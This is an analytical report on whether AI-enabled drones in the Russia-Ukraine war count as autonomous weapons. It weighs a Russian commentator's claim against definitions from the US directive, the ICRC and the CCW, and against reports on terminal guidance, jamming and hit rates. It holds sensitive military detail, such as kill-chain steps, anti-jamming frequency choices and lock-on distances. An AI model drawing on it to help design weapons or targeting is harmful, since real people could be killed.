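# Whether autonomous weapons are already killing daily in the Russia-Ukraine war

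## The claim that autonomous AI kills every day

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Members of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have debated such weapons for 13 years, at first as a future possibility. The war in Ukraine, which Russia escalated into a full-scale invasion in February 2022, has made them a present concern. Both armies now fight largely with drones, and both use software for some of the work that pilots used to do. People disagree about whether that software chooses whom to kill, and how often.

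In May 2026 the Russian military commentator Yuri Knutov told the Swedish outlet Dagens PS that autonomous AI kills every day in Ukraine and that strict controls come too late. Searches in Swedish, Russian and English found no copy of the article, so his statement is paraphrased here, and it is unknown whether he offered any proof. He could not have cited the two incidents that now dominate the debate, because both became public after May. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) dates the first public report of a Ukrainian test, in which drones allegedly killed Russian soldiers without human oversight, to 10 June. On 6 July a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, and AI allegedly chose its target.

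Knutov is a military historian who directs Russia's Museum of Air Defense Forces, according to the EurAsian Times, which adds that observers believe he has close ties with the Kremlin. He appears on state television, where he sometimes points out the military's weaknesses. After Ukraine hit three air bases deep inside Russia, he told a talk show that gaps had opened in the country's air defences because most systems had moved closer to Ukraine. In the same month as the Dagens PS statement, he urged Russia in the news outlet Gazeta.ru to strike "bases on the territory of Latvia" pre-emptively, along with the port of Odesa and Ukrainian bridges. BB.LV's *We Must Strike* (2026), a Latvian report on that interview, counts him among the experts "who are also propagandists". Latvians had their own reasons to be angry, since their government had just rejected a Russian accusation that it lets Ukraine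 attack from Latvian soil, but Knutov's quoted remarks are clearly partisan. His field is air defence and its history, and nothing in his published background suggests that he has access to the software in either side's drones. The claim may still be true, but it needs better support than his word.

The claim combines several assertions that need different evidence. Whether the weapons are autonomous depends on who or what picks the target, which could be settled by examining a wreck or the software, or by a frank operator's account. Whether they kill people is a separate question, since many of these drones hunt vehicles and footage of a burning truck seldom shows who was in it. "Every day" is about frequency, so one proven case, or even five, would not be enough. "Too late" is a political conclusion that could be wrong even if the other assertions were right.

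### The machines

An FPV ("first-person view") drone is a small attack drone whose pilot sees through its camera and flies it into the target. Ukrainian crews use FPVs against Russian positions up to 30 kilometres from the front, as George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War, a US research group, explains in Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, a translated France 24 investigation. Missiles and long-range drones reach refineries hundreds or thousands of kilometres away. Between about 30 and 120 kilometres from the front, Russia has been able to organise its supplies and prepare assaults in relative safety.

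Fixed-wing drones fill that gap because they fly farther on a battery than rotor drones do. The best known is the US-designed Hornet, which Russians call the "Martian-2". It is made of polystyrene, has a two-metre wingspan, costs about $6,000, launches from a catapult and carries a warhead of up to 4.5 kilograms. Russia has its own small fixed-wing attack drones, including the V2U, and uses the much larger Shahed for long-range raids. According to Frontliner's *AI soldier*, Russia launched 472 Shaheds in a single night before 1 June 2025.

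A fibre-optic drone trails a thin glass cable that carries video and commands, so it needs no radio link. The cable adds weight and can snag or break. Uncrewed ground vehicles evacuate the wounded, bring up supplies, clear mines and, according to the analyst Robert Tollast in RUSI's *‘Robots don’t bleed’*, "increasingly" fight. He doubts that they could hold territory by themselves, and compares them to tanks without infantry.

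### From finding a target to checking the hit

Armed forces call the steps of an attack the kill chain. The weapon must first navigate to the right area. A pilot can steer it there by camera, satellites can give it a position, or software can compare the ground below with stored images. The next step is detection, which means picking out a possible target in the picture. Detection depends heavily on optics, because software tends to miss an object that fills only a few pixels. Identification then establishes what the object is, such as a tank or a tractor, and whose it is. The Ukrainian surveillance drone Saker Scout can tell apart 64 types of Russian equipment, according to Frontliner. People are harder to identify. The head of a Ukrainian gun-robot maker warned in the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* that AI may fail to tell a Ukrainian soldier from a Russian one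 when both wear the same uniform.

A person or a machine then selects a specific target, such as one truck rather than the one behind it. In the usual arrangement, which Frontliner describes, a soldier with a tablet picks the target and decides whether to attack. Automation is already routine in the next stage, the strike. The drone locks onto the chosen image and flies the last few hundred metres alone, a function that engineers call terminal guidance. The last stage is assessment, in which somebody checks what the strike did, usually on video. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, chief executive of the Ukrainian drone developer The Fourth Law, described to the BBC a future drone that, after one press of a button on a phone, would find its target, drop explosives, assess the damage and fly home.

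Software can take over any of these steps and leave the rest to a person, and writers who call a drone "autonomous" often do not say which steps they mean. Accounts of the Hornet, for example, disagree about what is left to the operator. Cory Alpert writes in a Straits Times opinion piece, *The killing machines taking over men in Ukraine* (2026), that Hornets lock on and strike "all without human intervention". *American Hornet* (Shumlianskyi, 2026), which draws largely on Russian examinations of wreckage, instead describes software that marks recognised objects on a screen and an operator who decides which to attack. Khomenko, in *Ukraine Deploys Ex-Google CEO–Backed AI Hornet Drones Against Russian Logistics*, also describes an operator approving the target before the strike. Barros, however, told France 24 that the drone can "independently select its target" even without a connection to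 the pilot, but added that the precise role of AI in it remains unclear. The manufacturer, Perennial Autonomy, would not comment on the piloting system, and the Ukrainian army did not answer.

Shumlianskyi and Khomenko give the more specific accounts, and they agree that a person chooses. The important open question is what the drone does if the link fails before anyone has chosen. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a defence source who told Janes, the military publisher, that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, which is over a hundred a day. If the Hornet counts as autonomous, Knutov's "every day" is easy to believe, at least for attacks. Otherwise, the claim has to rest on much rarer events or on Russia's own drones.

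### Jamming and the shortage of soldiers

A piloted drone depends on radio to send its camera picture to the pilot and receive commands. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies so the receiver can't pick out the signal. Barros points out that no jammer covers every frequency at once, and that each one protects a limited area and needs recharging. Russian crews therefore mount some of them on the vehicles that drones attack, so the pilot may lose the picture seconds before impact. A flight instructor explains in Komersant's *Ukrainian AI-powered drones are already selecting their own targets* that the link can also fail when a distant drone drops below the radio horizon, the line past which the ground blocks the signal.

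Engineers can get around jamming by changing the drone's frequency or connecting it by cable. Shumlianskyi says the Hornet's designers chose video bands that typical Russian detectors largely miss and put the control channel among frequencies that the Russian army's own radios use, so a Russian unit trying to jam the drone may also cut off nearby Russian units. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reports that both armies had trouble getting machine learning to work at the front in 2024 and early 2025 and expanded their use of fibre-optic drones instead. But the enemy eventually finds the new frequency, and the cable's length limits the drone's range. Onboard software can guide the drone during its dive without any link. Frontliner credits this software with raising Ukraine's strike success rate from 30% to 80%, but doesn't give a source for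 either figure.

Interference with satellite navigation creates the same pressure at longer range. Serhii Beskrestnov, an electronic-warfare specialist who advises President Volodymyr Zelensky, expects jamming to cover all of Russia sooner or later, as he says it already covers Ukraine. In an interview summarised in Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026), he argued that Ukraine's deep-strike drones will then need another way to navigate, and that Russia's Shaheds will eventually use AI to identify targets.

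A drone can still hit a target chosen by a human after jamming cuts its link to the pilot. If the pilot has already picked a truck, for example, terminal guidance steers the drone into it. But when the link drops before the pilot has picked a target, the operator's side either loses the drone or lets its software choose one.

The shortage of soldiers creates even more pressure to let drones strike without a pilot's approval. A pilot who must approve each target can handle only a limited number of drones. Without that step, "a single operator can control strikes on multiple targets simultaneously", according to a drone developer for Ukraine's National Guard, call sign Walrus, quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*. Skilled pilots are scarce, and a Russian unit called Rubicon prioritizes killing them, which is a reason to launch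 from farther back. The pressure is probably greater on the Ukrainian side. "For the Russians, it's cheaper to send people," Yurii Poritskyi, chief executive of the robot maker DevDroid, said in NV's *How Ukrainian ground robots fight, deliver weapons, and save lives*. "We don't have people — so we build robots." But Russia's ratio of losses to recruits is starting to look grim too, according to Euromaidan Press.

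Poor performance holds both armies back. An officer of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that in battlefield tests, AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that human pilots could see, including Russian tanks. Better cameras and processors would help, but they would raise the price of drones that the armies intend to crash.

### The reports on the other side

Two findings count against Knutov's claim. The first is that piloted drones still outnumber semi-autonomous ones, which automate some steps while a person chooses the target. *Ukranian Drones*, an account of Ukrainian pilots at work near the Russian border, reports that most drones need a human pilot and only some new models can chase and strike a target once locked onto it. The second is that no single system automates a full mission, which Euromaidan Press concluded in April 2026 after more than a dozen interviews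 with developers, drone makers, military insiders and analysts of Russia. One interviewee, Kateryna Stepanenko, who works at the same institute as Barros, said that the "automatic decision-making component is still missing".

Neither finding refutes the claim outright. A small share of a very large number of drones could still kill somebody each day. A weapon also counts as autonomous in the sense used here if it selects its own target, even if a pilot does the rest. For example, a pilot might fly it to a stretch of road and leave it to pick a truck. Walrus told Euromaidan Press that both sides "already have this capability" but that it is "not widely employed", which fits poorly with the article's headline.

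Two papers from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reach different conclusions about the two armies. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* says that fully autonomous warfare remains an aspiration in Ukraine and that human oversight is still critical in decisions to engage. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* judges that Russia has "likely fielded" a fully autonomous system, the V2U, because Ukrainian technicians found no parts for operator control in the drones they took apart. If that is right, the strongest evidence for Knutov's claim comes from a weapon fielded by his own country, Russia.

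### Who gains from which account

Almost everybody who describes these weapons in public has an interest in how they are seen. A Russian commentator such as Knutov can use talk of daily killing by machines in Ukraine to turn attention to Kyiv and its American suppliers, and the conclusion that it is "too late" suits any government that would rather not sign anything. Ukrainian officials have reasons both to exaggerate and to play down what their weapons do. They want allies to see Ukraine as a technological leader, and Danylo Tsvok, who heads the defence ministry's AI centre, stressed Ukraine's need to decide faster than its enemy in an Associated Press interview carried by Newsday. They also want to look lawful, and Small Wars Journal notes that Ukraine officially does not field weapons that select targets without humans. They have no such reason to hold back about Russian drones. The evidence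 that AI chose the final target in the Zaporizhzhia strike comes from Ukraine's military and its investigators, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian summary of a New York Times report. Manufacturers have products to sell. The account of the Ukrainian test rests on the word of a drone developer, Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, and Azhnyuk, who told the BBC that thousands of fully autonomous systems could be in place by the end of 2026, runs a company that works on them. Campaigners need to show that the danger is already here and that rules can still help. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, wrote days before the November treaty talks in Geneva that such machines have already killed, although in August the United Nations had described the world as only "dangerously close" to that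 point, according to Fortune's *UN warns world is ‘dangerously close’ to letting machines autonomously target* (2026). Castellanos-Jankiewicz and Knutov agree that the killing has begun but disagree about whether rules can still do any good.

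## What makes a weapon autonomous

Official definitions of an autonomous weapon are worded almost alike. As CSIS paraphrases it, Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, applies the term to a system that can select and engage (attack) targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) uses nearly the same definition, and the UN guidance cited in JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) adds only that the weapon also identifies the target. People differ in how they apply these definitions to particular weapons, and Knutov's claim can be true or false depending on the interpretation.

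### The wording in Washington and Geneva

The 2023 edition of the US directive has a separate category for semi-autonomous weapons, which are meant to attack only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A weapon that needs no approval to attack counts as autonomous even if an operator can override it. The directive does not apply to mines.

Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, has described autonomous weapons as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. Once activated, the weapon strikes when a sensor reading matches a general "target profile", so the user does not choose the specific target and may not know what it is or exactly when the weapon will hit it. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts*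 (2026), the ICRC endorsed the draft definition then before the UN expert group in Geneva as "workable and principled". It also wants a ban on autonomous weapons triggered "by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons".

The Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Its December draft, *Rolling text* (2025), describes such a system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A system still qualifies if a person sets the parameters of the target or if it damages or destroys only equipment.

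States had argued at length over the word "identify". In the September 2025 version, the weapon only had to select and engage, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, a bulletin from the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* (2026) recounts that the chair later restored "identify". A weapon has to perform every function on the list to qualify, so each added function narrows the category. A mine's pressure fuse, for example, arguably selects whatever drives over it, but it's hard to argue that it identifies anything.

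The group's last session opened on 31 August 2026, and the draft now contained an exclusion. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript, records delegates reading it aloud. A system falls outside the category when the people "planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack" determine "the specific target or specific group of targets". At the same meeting, South Africa asked for the words "positively identify", hoping to make the weapons more reliable and their users easier to hold to account. But the change might have let the least reliable weapons escape the definition, because a drone that mistakes a tractor for a tank has not positively identified anything.

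On 4 September the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told delegates how to read the version they were about to adopt. According to a United Nations transcript, he said that the category depends on what a system "is capable of", and that the group had rejected proposals to consider the system's purpose or primary function instead. The group adopted its report, including this characterization, by consensus the same day, as he confirmed a week later at a preparatory meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. More governments have backed this wording than any other, including Russia, Ukraine and the United States. It binds none of them, and the November conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

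The United States and Russia had also wanted the definition to mention killing. Russia proposed the phrase "causing death to a person", because otherwise the text would cover attacks that only damage infrastructure. France objected to defining lethality at all, since the laws of war contain no such definition. Under the December wording, a drone that independently finds and burns an empty truck is an autonomous weapon, so a count of autonomous weapon attacks in Ukraine could include attacks that killed no one.

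### Choosing a place, a class or one object

Most of the difficulty lies in the word "selects", because somebody always chooses something before launch. They may choose a place, such as a road junction or a pair of coordinates. They may choose a class of object, such as tanks, or any transmitter whose signal resembles that of a certain radar. Or they may choose one object, such as a truck that a pilot can see on a screen.

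These choices leave very different amounts for software to decide. A pilot who picks out one truck has at least had the chance to notice a red cross on its side. An officer who orders a drone to attack trucks along ten kilometres of road has left that judgement to software for every truck. The difference grows with time, because a target's status can change. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians. An order to attack "buses on this road" may be right in the morning and wrong by the afternoon. The ICRC therefore wants to restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars, and it regretted that the drafters had removed that restriction.

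The dispute in Geneva centered on the word "group". The exclusion applies when a person chooses a "specific group of targets", and the ICRC warned at the United Nations session that governments might read this as "tanks in general". An army could then send out a weapon to hunt tanks, let it decide which ones to hit, and claim that a human had selected the target. Pakistan raised the same concern, noting that armed forces usually define groups by their characteristics. If such a group counted as specific, the definition would cover very little. Its delegate described the typical weapon of concern as a munition that is sent against a category of objects over a wide area and a long period and chooses its own engagements.

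In den Bosch settled the point before the group adopted its report, explaining that a specific group is one the attackers have determined themselves, such as "a particular formation that the personnel identified". If they name only a category and the system selects which objects in it to attack, the system is autonomous. The American delegate had already accepted that setting criteria for a target does not exclude a weapon from the definition, so the US and CCW texts are close on this point.

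The explanation leaves a grey area that matters in Ukraine, where drones attack supply convoys. Suppose a crew sees five trucks on a reconnaissance video and sends three drones at them, and software decides which truck each drone hits. Under this reading, the drones are not autonomous weapons because the crew identified a particular formation, even though no person chose the individual trucks. The same drones would be autonomous weapons if the crew had sent them down the same road an hour earlier, before any trucks appeared.

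The example also shows a tension within the CCW text. In den Bosch stressed capability, while the exclusion depends on what the crew did in a given attack. A drone that can work either way seems to fall within the category on some flights and outside it on others. Knutov's claim is about killings, so it depends on how drones were used in actual flights. An inventory of drones that could choose their own targets would not show that they do so every day.

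### In, on and out of the loop

People also commonly describe human control in terms of a loop. With a human in the loop, the weapon can't strike until a person approves the target. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself unless a person vetoes the strike in time. With the human out of the loop, nobody approves the attack or can stop it once the weapon is activated.

Writers do not always distinguish being in the loop from being on the loop. CSIS calls the Ukrainian approach "human-in-the-loop" but explains that operators can override the autonomous functions, which most people would call being on the loop. Elsewhere, the same paper says that only people decide to engage, which would put them in the loop. The distinction matters because the US directive counts a weapon as autonomous if its operator can only override it. A weapon with an off switch can evidently still be autonomous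 under the CCW draft of December 2025, which asks states to ensure that autonomous weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner".

If jamming cuts the link, a drone that needs approval can't attack a new target, but a drone that needs only the absence of a veto carries on, and the operator can no longer stop it, though nobody decided that this should happen. Even with a good link, the operator may not have time to veto an attack. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers its last 300 metres in about 11 seconds, and an operator watching several drones may not be looking at the right screen.

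Whether a human is in the loop also doesn't reliably show who chose the target. A person may choose a truck as the target, for example, and the pilot may then be unable to call the drone back during terminal guidance.

Neither Ukraine nor Russia has accepted that a person must approve every strike. Ukraine's delegate told the United Nations session that the notions of judgement and control "are not absolute" and that the rules must allow for realistic scenarios of use. Russia agrees that human control helps weapons comply with the law but wants each state to decide what form that control takes, according to the United Nations record of its statement at the September preparatory meeting.

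### Looser and stricter meanings in the war

Ukraine has no legal or policy definition of autonomy or autonomous weapons, according to a CSIS study based on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers. Ukrainian sources often use "autonomous" for anything uncrewed, or for a machine with one basic automatic function such as navigation. In December 2024, for example, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with dozens of remotely controlled ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. Someone who translated a Ukrainian account of such an attack literally could easily report it as autonomous.

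The CSIS paper also uses a much more demanding standard, the US military's description of autonomy in general as the ability to reach goals with little or no supervision in complex and unpredictable surroundings. CSIS judged that nothing on the Ukrainian battlefield met it. But this standard measures competence, and a weapon can fall short of it and still choose whom to hit. A drone needs very little intelligence to dive at the first vehicle-shaped thing on a road. The finding that the war has no true autonomy therefore does not rule out autonomous weapons as the US directive defines them, which CSIS treats as a narrower category.

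War reporters sometimes apply a stricter test. Euromaidan Press reserves the term "fully autonomous" for weapons that navigate, detect, select and strike without a human pilot, "all in one package", and on that basis reported that none exist yet. A National Guard drone programmer with the call sign Jack told the outlet that existing weapons have "task-level autonomy", such as tracking and terminal guidance. In the same interview, he described Ukraine as "already deep into practical battlefield autonomy". The two remarks are consistent, but they could be used to support opposite headlines.

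The official definitions do not require a weapon to navigate or to be a single unit. Russia insisted in Geneva that the CCW text must cover systems whose attacking and target-selecting parts are in separate units, and France read the draft the same way. For example, a reconnaissance drone could find a gun, choose it as the target and pass its position to an attack drone, with no person involved. The pair would meet the CCW description, but neither drone would qualify under the Euromaidan Press test.

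### Older weapons and six hard cases

Weapons that attack without a person choosing the individual target are much older than AI. An anti-tank mine explodes when it detects enough weight or metal. The Israeli Harpy, in service since the 1990s, circles over an area and dives at a radar transmitter whose signal matches one in its library. The German SMArt 155 artillery shell, which Ukrainian gunners have fired at Russian armour, releases two submunitions that scan the ground as they fall and shoot at a vehicle that fits a stored pattern. In each case people choose the area and the kind of target, and a sensor determines which individual target is attacked. Chile's delegate told the United Nations session that the CCW category is not restricted to systems that contain AI, so old and simple weapons can fall within it.

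The table applies the wording of each definition to six weapons. The entries are interpretations of the texts, not official rulings. The CCW column follows In den Bosch's explanation, and the last column uses the test in Euromaidan Press.

| Weapon | What a person chose | US directive (2023) | ICRC | CCW group (2026) | Whole mission in one package |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-tank mine | A place | Outside its scope | Yes | Arguable, since a fuse may not "identify" | No |
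| Shahed flying to fixed coordinates | A point on the map | No | No | No | No |
| Radar-seeking loitering munition | An area and a class of transmitter | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, read literally |
| FPV drone locked onto a vehicle its pilot marked | One object | No | No | No | No |
| Drone sent to a place to find a class of object there | A place and a class | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if no pilot flies it there |
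| Gun turret that waits for approval | One object | No | No | No, unless it can also fire without approval | No |

A Shahed may fly for hours with nobody at the controls, but whoever entered the coordinates decided what it would hit. If a lorry at those coordinates drives away before the drone arrives, the drone strikes empty ground. The Shahed would count as autonomous if Russia gave it software to look for targets near the end of its flight, as Beskrestnov expects.

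The turret is hard to classify. The US directive defines semi-autonomous weapons by their intended use, so a turret meant to fire only at targets its operator has selected counts as semi-autonomous. The CCW group refused to make purpose the test. If operator approval is just a setting that a technician can switch off, the turret is capable of selecting and attacking targets by itself, and under In den Bosch's reading it could count as autonomous from the day it leaves the factory.

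Taken literally, the strictest test would mean that fully autonomous weapons have existed for about three decades, because the Harpy flies to its area, detects a signal, selects a transmitter and strikes it with no pilot at any stage. Euromaidan Press probably meant a machine that recognises objects by sight in a cluttered landscape. That is a much harder technical problem, since a parked truck, unlike a radar, transmits no signal. The outlet's conclusion makes sense as a judgement about computer vision but is too broad as a statement about weapons.

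### The disagreement that a shared definition would leave

Much of the disagreement over Knutov's claim comes from these different definitions. If "autonomous" means uncrewed, the claim is true but trivial, because remotely piloted drones kill people in Ukraine all the time. If it includes terminal guidance, the claim is very likely true, given how many drones with that feature both armies use. Under the ICRC's wording, anti-tank mines would count as autonomous, so a version of the claim would be true without any AI, although Knutov specifically blamed AI. If the weapon has to carry out the whole mission by sight, the interviews that Euromaidan Press published in April 2026 are strong evidence against the claim.

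If everyone adopted the CCW group's definition, as explained by its chair, remotely piloted drones, FPVs that chase a marked vehicle and Shaheds flying to a fixed point would no longer be in dispute. Nearly all the remaining disagreement would be about one row of the table, drones that go to a place and look for a class of object there. People would still disagree about whether either army uses such drones, how often, and how many people they kill.

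It is hard to tell from the outside whether the crew or the drone chose the target. Investigators who take a wreck apart can find a camera, a processor and perhaps a list of the objects that the software recognises, and infer from these what the drone was able to do. But they may not be able to tell whether the crew had marked one truck before the link failed or had only told the drone to look for trucks. The absence of a radio doesn't prove that the drone chose its own target, because a crew can load the coordinates or the image of a particular building before launch. Video of the impact usually looks the same in either case. The crew's orders and the drone's log, if it survived, would settle the matter, but an army at war has little reason to publish either.

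## Drones that steer themselves onto a target a person has chosen

Drones with terminal guidance fall outside the American and CCW definitions of an autonomous weapon because a pilot marks the target. They still matter for Knutov's claim because both armies use them daily, and leaving them out of a count of autonomous killings makes sense only if the pilot really chooses the target.

### From the pilot's mark to the impact

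*Ukrainian Drones*, C.J. Chivers's article in the New York Times Magazine at the end of 2025, describes a strike that shows how terminal guidance works. A surveillance drone had found signs of a Russian drone team in abandoned warehouses near Borysivka, a small occupied village on the Russian border. A Ukrainian pilot attacked them twice with ordinary FPVs, and Russian jammers stopped both. Another pilot, with the call sign Lipa, then tried with a Bumblebee, a US-designed quadcopter. His navigator, Bober, checked the camera picture against a digital map and agreed that they had found the right building. Lipa flicked a switch, and the drone dived by itself. It lost its link to the crew on the way down, kept going and exploded against an outer wall. It was unclear whether the explosion hurt any Russian soldiers.

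The pilot places a marker over an object in the camera picture. In each new frame, software on the drone looks for the same object and corrects the course to keep heading towards it. This tracking doesn't need a radio link, which can fail even without jamming. Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst in Ukraine's 413th drone regiment and a former drone operator, told Business Insider that the Hornet's satellite connection can drop out during a sharp turn or a steep dive. *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site 24 Канал, summarises the interview.

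Software can follow an object without identifying it. Chivers watched a demonstration by NORDA Dynamics, a Ukrainian company that makes Underdog, a module that adds terminal guidance to other manufacturers' FPVs. A test pilot, Janusz, put a cursor over a moving car, locked on and lifted his hands from the controls. The drone dived almost to the windscreen before he took over again and pulled it away. He repeated this for half an hour, and the driver never managed to evade the drone. When the cursor passed over the van Janusz was sitting in, the option to lock on appeared for that too.

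The conditions were easy, with daylight, low speeds, no branches or power lines, and only one car to follow. Trackers do worse at the front. Shumlianskyi, relying on Russian examinations of Hornets, mentions cases in which the drone missed because the automatic lock failed to account for small obstacles, and others in which it switched from its original target to infantry. Shumlianskyi infers that small teams of soldiers may be on the drone's list of priority targets. But the operator may have redirected it, or the tracker may have slipped from one moving object to another. If the tracker slipped, the drone attacked people nobody had chosen, even though it wasn't designed to do so.

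### Lock distances and hit rates

Published figures for the distance at which these drones lock onto a target range from about 300 to 2,000 metres. Shumlianskyi puts the Hornet's average at 300 to 500 metres. Underdog's manufacturer says its early versions locked on from 400 metres, and that this had increased to 2,000 metres by the summer of 2025.

These distances determine how long the drone may fly without its pilot's control. The Hornet dives at up to 200 kilometres an hour, so it covers the last 300 to 500 metres in five to nine seconds. An FPV flying at 70 miles an hour, about the top speed that Chivers gives for small multicopters, would take roughly a minute to cover two kilometres. Locking on from farther away lets the pilot hand over control before the drone comes within range of the jammers around a target. But the pilot then has to choose the target from a smaller image, and a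 minute is long enough for a bus to pull up beside a truck. The pilot can break off the attack if the link still works, as Janusz did, but otherwise the drone will hit whatever it is tracking.

Hit rates are harder to establish because most of the published figures come from people who build, buy or fight these drones. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* repeats the most dramatic figures, which come from CSIS. GZERO Media's *Ukraine aims to produce game-changing drones* gives another estimate, from Max Makarchuk of Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence-technology platform. Kirichenko (2025), on the US Army War College's website, gives nearly the same numbers. For individual models, the sources are a Bumblebee sales pamphlet that Chivers obtained and a Russian Telegram channel's claim about the Hornet, quoted in Modern Ghana.

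| Drones | Hit rate without AI guidance | Hit rate with it | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPVs | 10–20% | 70–80% | Think-tank study based on interviews |
| Ukrainian drones | 30–50% | "Could" reach 80% | Estimate by a Ukrainian official |
| FPVs | 30–50% | About 80% | Article on a US military college's website |
| Bumblebee | Not given | Over 70% | Manufacturer's pamphlet |
| Hornet | Not given | Over 80% | Russian Telegram channel |

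None of these figures comes with a count of launches and hits. Makarchuk's 80% was a forecast, whereas Kirichenko presents the same improvement as something AI has already achieved. Frontliner's unsourced jump from 30% to 80% seems similar too. The forecast may have come true, or writers may have repeated one official's estimate and dropped the "could". The Telegram channel at least had no product to sell, but Russians who study Ukrainian drones have their own reason to stress the danger, since they want their army to take it seriously.

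It is also unclear which drones the percentages are based on. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones, loses 50 on the way to nets, shotguns and jamming, and hits with 40 of the rest. Its hit rate is 40% if it counts every launch and 80% if it counts only the drones that got close enough to lock on. A manufacturer will prefer the second figure, and the pamphlet's phrase, a "direct-hit rate via autonomous terminal guidance", suggests that the percentages were calculated that way.

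The benefit must also depend heavily on jamming, and in a place without jammers a good pilot might gain nothing from the software. A captain who brings new technology into Ukraine's Khartia Brigade, where Lipa and Bober serve, told Chivers that AI-enhanced weapons tend to be less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. That is compatible with the table if it compares the software with pilots who lose their video just before impact. One such pilot, call sign Mex, hit what looked like a Russian tank about 20 kilometres away. "Without additional guidance we wouldn't have reached it", he said in an account carried by The Gaze.

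Other changes came at the same time. A Hornet operator with the call sign Chicago told NV (2026) that the rise in efficiency was due not only to one platform but also to better tactics, more experienced crews, closer work with intelligence and quicker decisions. Terminal guidance probably makes a large difference against a target protected by jamming, but the claim that it quadruples the hit rate of FPVs in general needs better evidence.

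### The drones in use

In 2024 a senior official told Reuters that Ukraine was using dozens of domestically made systems that could take drones to their targets without a pilot. The Christian Science Monitor, which carried the story as *Ukraine's AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*, reported that only a small share of the fleet had them. According to Trench Art, AI targeting spread widely in 2025 among short-range FPVs and in 2026 among fixed-wing drones that strike farther behind the front. Fully piloted drones still caused most battlefield wounds when Chivers was writing.

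The Bumblebee is the best documented of these weapons. Its maker, now called Perennial Autonomy, is a venture of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and also makes the Hornet. Ukrainian brigades began combat trials in the winter of 2024–25. One early drone hit the entrance to a root cellar where Russian soldiers were sheltering. In January 2025 another stopped a moving supply truck, and in April two Bumblebees disabled a heavily protected armoured vehicle that carried a jammer. The manufacturer's pamphlet lists more than 1,000 combat flights by that spring, and pilots told Chivers that they had flown thousands more since. By April 2026 Ukraine had received tens of thousands of Bumblebees, according to a source close to the company cited in *Tens of thousands of Perennial Autonomy's Bumblebee V1 UAVs in Ukraine* (Rozouvan, 2026).

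The number of Bumblebee flights is a poor measure of how many people the drones kill. Crews send them mainly against artillery and supply vehicles, but also use them to carry radio relays and deliver blood to bunkers where medics treat the wounded. Some attacks also combine several weapons. Serhii, a combat pilot and technical consultant in Khartia, described one in which two Bumblebees burned the camouflage off a howitzer's bunker and broke through its roof, and an ordinary FPV flew inside. A third Bumblebee then scattered ten anti-personnel mines around the site. Under the ICRC's wording, the mines were the autonomous weapons in this attack.

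Ukrainian pilots told Chivers that a person has to designate the target before a Bumblebee attacks. The drone's software draws green squares around soldiers, bunkers and vehicles, often before the pilot has noticed them, and the pilot picks one. Rozouvan's source likewise said the company had "intentionally built" the drone not to be fully autonomous. One report by Russian engineers who took apart a captured Bumblebee described a machine that could fly complex routes independently of a pilot. The engineers nicknamed it "Marsianin", or Martian, because they thought it descended from NASA's small Mars helicopter, which probably explains why Russians call the Hornet "Martian-2".

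With other Ukrainian products, too, the operator selects a target and the drone then tracks it. NORDA had supplied more than 50,000 Underdog modules by the end of 2025, according to Chivers. The Fourth Law, Azhnyuk's company, sells a module called the TFL-1 that manufacturers can fit to various drones, and F-Drones makes the LITAVR. People can also choose the target much earlier. In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukraine hid drones in trucks near Russian air bases. According to 24 Канал, drones that lost their signal continued without a pilot along a programmed route and struck their assigned targets. Planners had chosen what to hit before the trucks arrived.

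Software from X-Drone, another Ukrainian company, comes closer to choosing its own target. It helps a long-range drone reach an area such as a seaport, then looks for a ship, a fuel tank or a parked aircraft. The company's founder said that a drone can fly 500 kilometres and miss by a little, so "now we train on an oil tank and it hits." A pilot named Andrii, who flew more than 100 missions with the software in 2025, told Chivers that he went to places where reconnaissance had already spotted a valuable target, then handed over control. When the software looks for one radar that somebody has already found, it is doing terminal guidance with an extra search. If the order were to attack any ship in the harbour, the software would select which one.

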